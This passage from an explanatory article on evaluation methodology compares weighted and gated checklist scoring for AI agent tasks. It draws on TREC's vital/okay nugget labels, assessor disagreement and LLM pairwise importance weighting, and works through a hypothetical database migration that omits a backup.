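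Chance might also explain the ten negative correlations. With about 14 items per checklist, chance alone typically shifts a rank correlation by about 0.28, and the published significance test implies that the 48 correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.30. They could therefore vary this much even if every checklist had the same weak positive relationship. The data support a weak average correlation better than they support the claim that particular checklists have their weights backwards.

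### Vital and okay facts

An older dispute offers better evidence because people did the labelling. In 2003, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began testing systems on questions such as "Who is Aaron Copland?". For each question, one assessor listed the relevant facts and labelled each as vital (a good answer must contain it) or okay (worthwhile but not essential). The main part of the score was the share of the vital facts that the answer contained. Okay facts didn't count towards that share and only allowed the answer to be longer before a penalty applied.

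An answer with no vital facts therefore scored zero, however many okay facts it contained. For a question about the F-16 fighter, the only vital fact was that the first ones were built in 1974. At least half of the systems scored zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005.

Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, asked nine more people to label the same facts. The number of questions with a median score of zero in the 2004 test ranged from 29 to 49, depending on whose labels they used. The ranking of systems varied less, and its average correlation with the official ranking (Kendall's tau) was between 0.88 and 0.92 in each of the three years.

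They proposed replacing the two labels with weights based on votes. A fact's weight is the number of assessors who call it vital, divided by the highest number for any fact on that question. For AARP, an American organisation for older people, the weights included:

| Fact | Official label | Weight from ten assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Largest organisation for seniors | Vital | 1.0 |
| Members must be 50 or over | Vital | 0.9 |
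| More than 30 million members | Vital | 0.8 |
| Largest organisation that charges dues | Vital | 0.7 |
| Volunteers do most of the work | Okay | 0.2 |
| Shortened its name to attract baby boomers | Okay | 0.0 |

In this case, the official assessor and the larger group largely agreed. Across all the questions, using the votes reduced the number of questions with a median score of zero to 17, 23 and 27 in the three years. The new rankings also agreed better with those from each assessor's own labels. The average correlations were 0.93 to 0.94, though these are slightly inflated because each assessor's votes helped set the weights. Adding a second assessor produced most of the gain in agreement, and about five assessors were enough to achieve most of the reduction in zero medians.

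*Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) reports the results of NIST's 2006 trial of the method. Eight assessors labelled each fact vital or okay, and the assessor who had written each list labelled it again later. On a question about Prince Edward's wedding, that assessor first labelled the couple's long courtship vital and later okay. The courtship was labelled vital in three of the nine sets of labels. The titles the Queen granted the couple were labelled vital in four, although the original assessor had marked them okay both times.

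When systems' scores were averaged over all 75 questions, those based on one assessor's labels correlated at 0.987 with those based on the votes. For single questions, the correlation was only 0.870. Wrong labels may therefore have little effect on a ranking over many tasks but still make the score on one task misleading. The votes also made the comparison more precise, showing significant differences between 617 of 1,711 pairs of entries, compared with 557 using one assessor's labels.

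Dang and Lin acknowledge that the votes describe an average user who may not exist, while one assessor's labels at least reflect what a real person wanted. They therefore also scored each answer separately under every assessor's labels and averaged the scores, which gave nearly the same results as the votes.

An evaluator could do the same with a gate. Suppose three of five experts would fail any migration without a backup and two would not. Attempt A would get zero from three experts and 90% from two, an average of 36%. The average reflects the disagreement fairly, but someone deciding whether to release the agent still has to decide whether a missing backup should fail the attempt.

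The TREC results may exaggerate how much experts would disagree about safeguards. The assessors quickly judged whether facts were interesting, which is partly a matter of taste, whereas whether a company can recover its records without a backup is mostly a question of fact.

### Asking a language model

Evaluators have since revived the vital and okay labels for answers that language models write from retrieved documents (*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, 2024). In *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), NIST assessors again wrote lists of up to 20 facts and labelled their importance by the 2003 procedure. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) uses GPT-4o both to write the facts and to decide which are vital.

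A model can label thousands of checklists cheaply, but its numerical ratings may be inconsistent. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, therefore ask it only which of two items is more important. The method works as follows:

1. The model compares every pair of items twice, in both orders. If the two answers conflict, the pair counts as a tie.
2. The winner of each pair gets a fixed ratio over the loser, such as 3 to 1. A program finds the set of weights that best fits all the ratios (the principal eigenvector of the matrix of comparisons).
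3. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, for instance because the model prefers the backup to the log, the log to the summary and the summary to the backup, it compares all the pairs again with its earlier reasons in view.

For ten items, each round takes 90 questions. On six sets of paired responses, these weights matched the known preferences better than either equal weights or weights a model had assigned directly.

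The method is less suited to finding critical items, because it uses the same fixed ratio whether one item is slightly or vastly more important than another. Suppose the model ranks the backup above each of the other nine migration items and treats those nine as equal. With a ratio of 3 to 1, the backup gets a quarter of the total weight, so Attempt A scores 75%. The backup would outweigh the other nine together only if the ratio were above 9. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether failing a particular item makes the work unusable.

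### What a wrong label does

An author can leave a critical item unmarked or mark a trivial one as critical. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, the two attempts at the migration score as follows. The one-page summary is among the three minor items that B missed:

| Labels | A, weighted | B, weighted | A, gated | B, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the backup is critical | 60% | 88% | 0% | 70% |
| Backup wrongly marked as major | 83% | 83% | 90% | 70% |
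| Backup wrongly marked as minor | 94% | 81% | 90% | 70% |
| One-page summary also marked as critical | 71% | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Labeling an item one level too low distorts the score less with weights than with a gate. If the author marks the backup as major instead of critical, it still counts three times as much as a minor item, and A and B tie. A gate applies only to critical items, so the same mistake removes it and A scores 20 points higher than B.

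Marking the summary as critical is also worse under a gate than under weights. An agent that did everything else perfectly but let its summary run to a second page would score 71% under the weights and zero under the gate.

This error is easier to notice, though, because good work keeps getting zeros and someone will eventually ask why. When an author leaves a critical item unmarked, bad attempts get high scores, which few people investigate. Evaluators can look for these omissions by showing an expert some high-scoring attempts, with the items they failed, and asking whether the work is usable.

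The number of votes required for a gate affects both errors. Suppose each expert fails to mark the backup as critical 10% of the time, and wrongly marks each of the other nine items 10% of the time. If the experts' mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Who must call an item critical | Backup becomes a gate | At least one other item becomes a gate |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 90% | 61% |
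| Three or more of five | 99% | 7% |
| All five | 59% | Under 0.1% |

A single expert labeling a long list will often create an unnecessary gate, even with a low error rate per item. Requiring a unanimous vote nearly eliminates those gates but fails to mark the backup item as critical two times in five. A majority vote does much better in this example, although real experts in one field tend to overlook the same things. A sensible compromise is to use the majority's labels and have the panel discuss any item they disagree on.

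### Requirements that nobody listed

If the backup isn't on the checklist, no scoring rule can account for it. Attempt A passes the other nine items, so it scores 100% on the pass ratio, the all-must-pass rule, the weighted average and the gate. The panel can't fix this by voting, because its members vote only on items already on the checklist. Lin and Demner-Fushman accept the same limit in their method, which asks new assessors to relabel an existing list of facts.

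Checking each item on a checklist won't reveal that other items are missing. When Aich and colleagues deleted half the items from each checklist, the remaining items still looked sound individually. The lists were shorter and covered the task's objectives less well, but an evaluator who hasn't seen the full list doesn't know how long it should be.

Aich and colleagues suggest listing every requirement in the instruction and checking that each has an item. This would catch a missing item for a backup the client had asked for, but not for one the client forgot to mention. To find unstated requirements, the checklist's author has to anticipate mistakes or observe them. Heiner and colleagues do both. A quarter of the items in *sudo L7* concern plausible mistakes the agent should avoid, such as breaking a neighbouring part of the software. The team also runs several agents on each task many times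 to see whether the checklist covers what they do.
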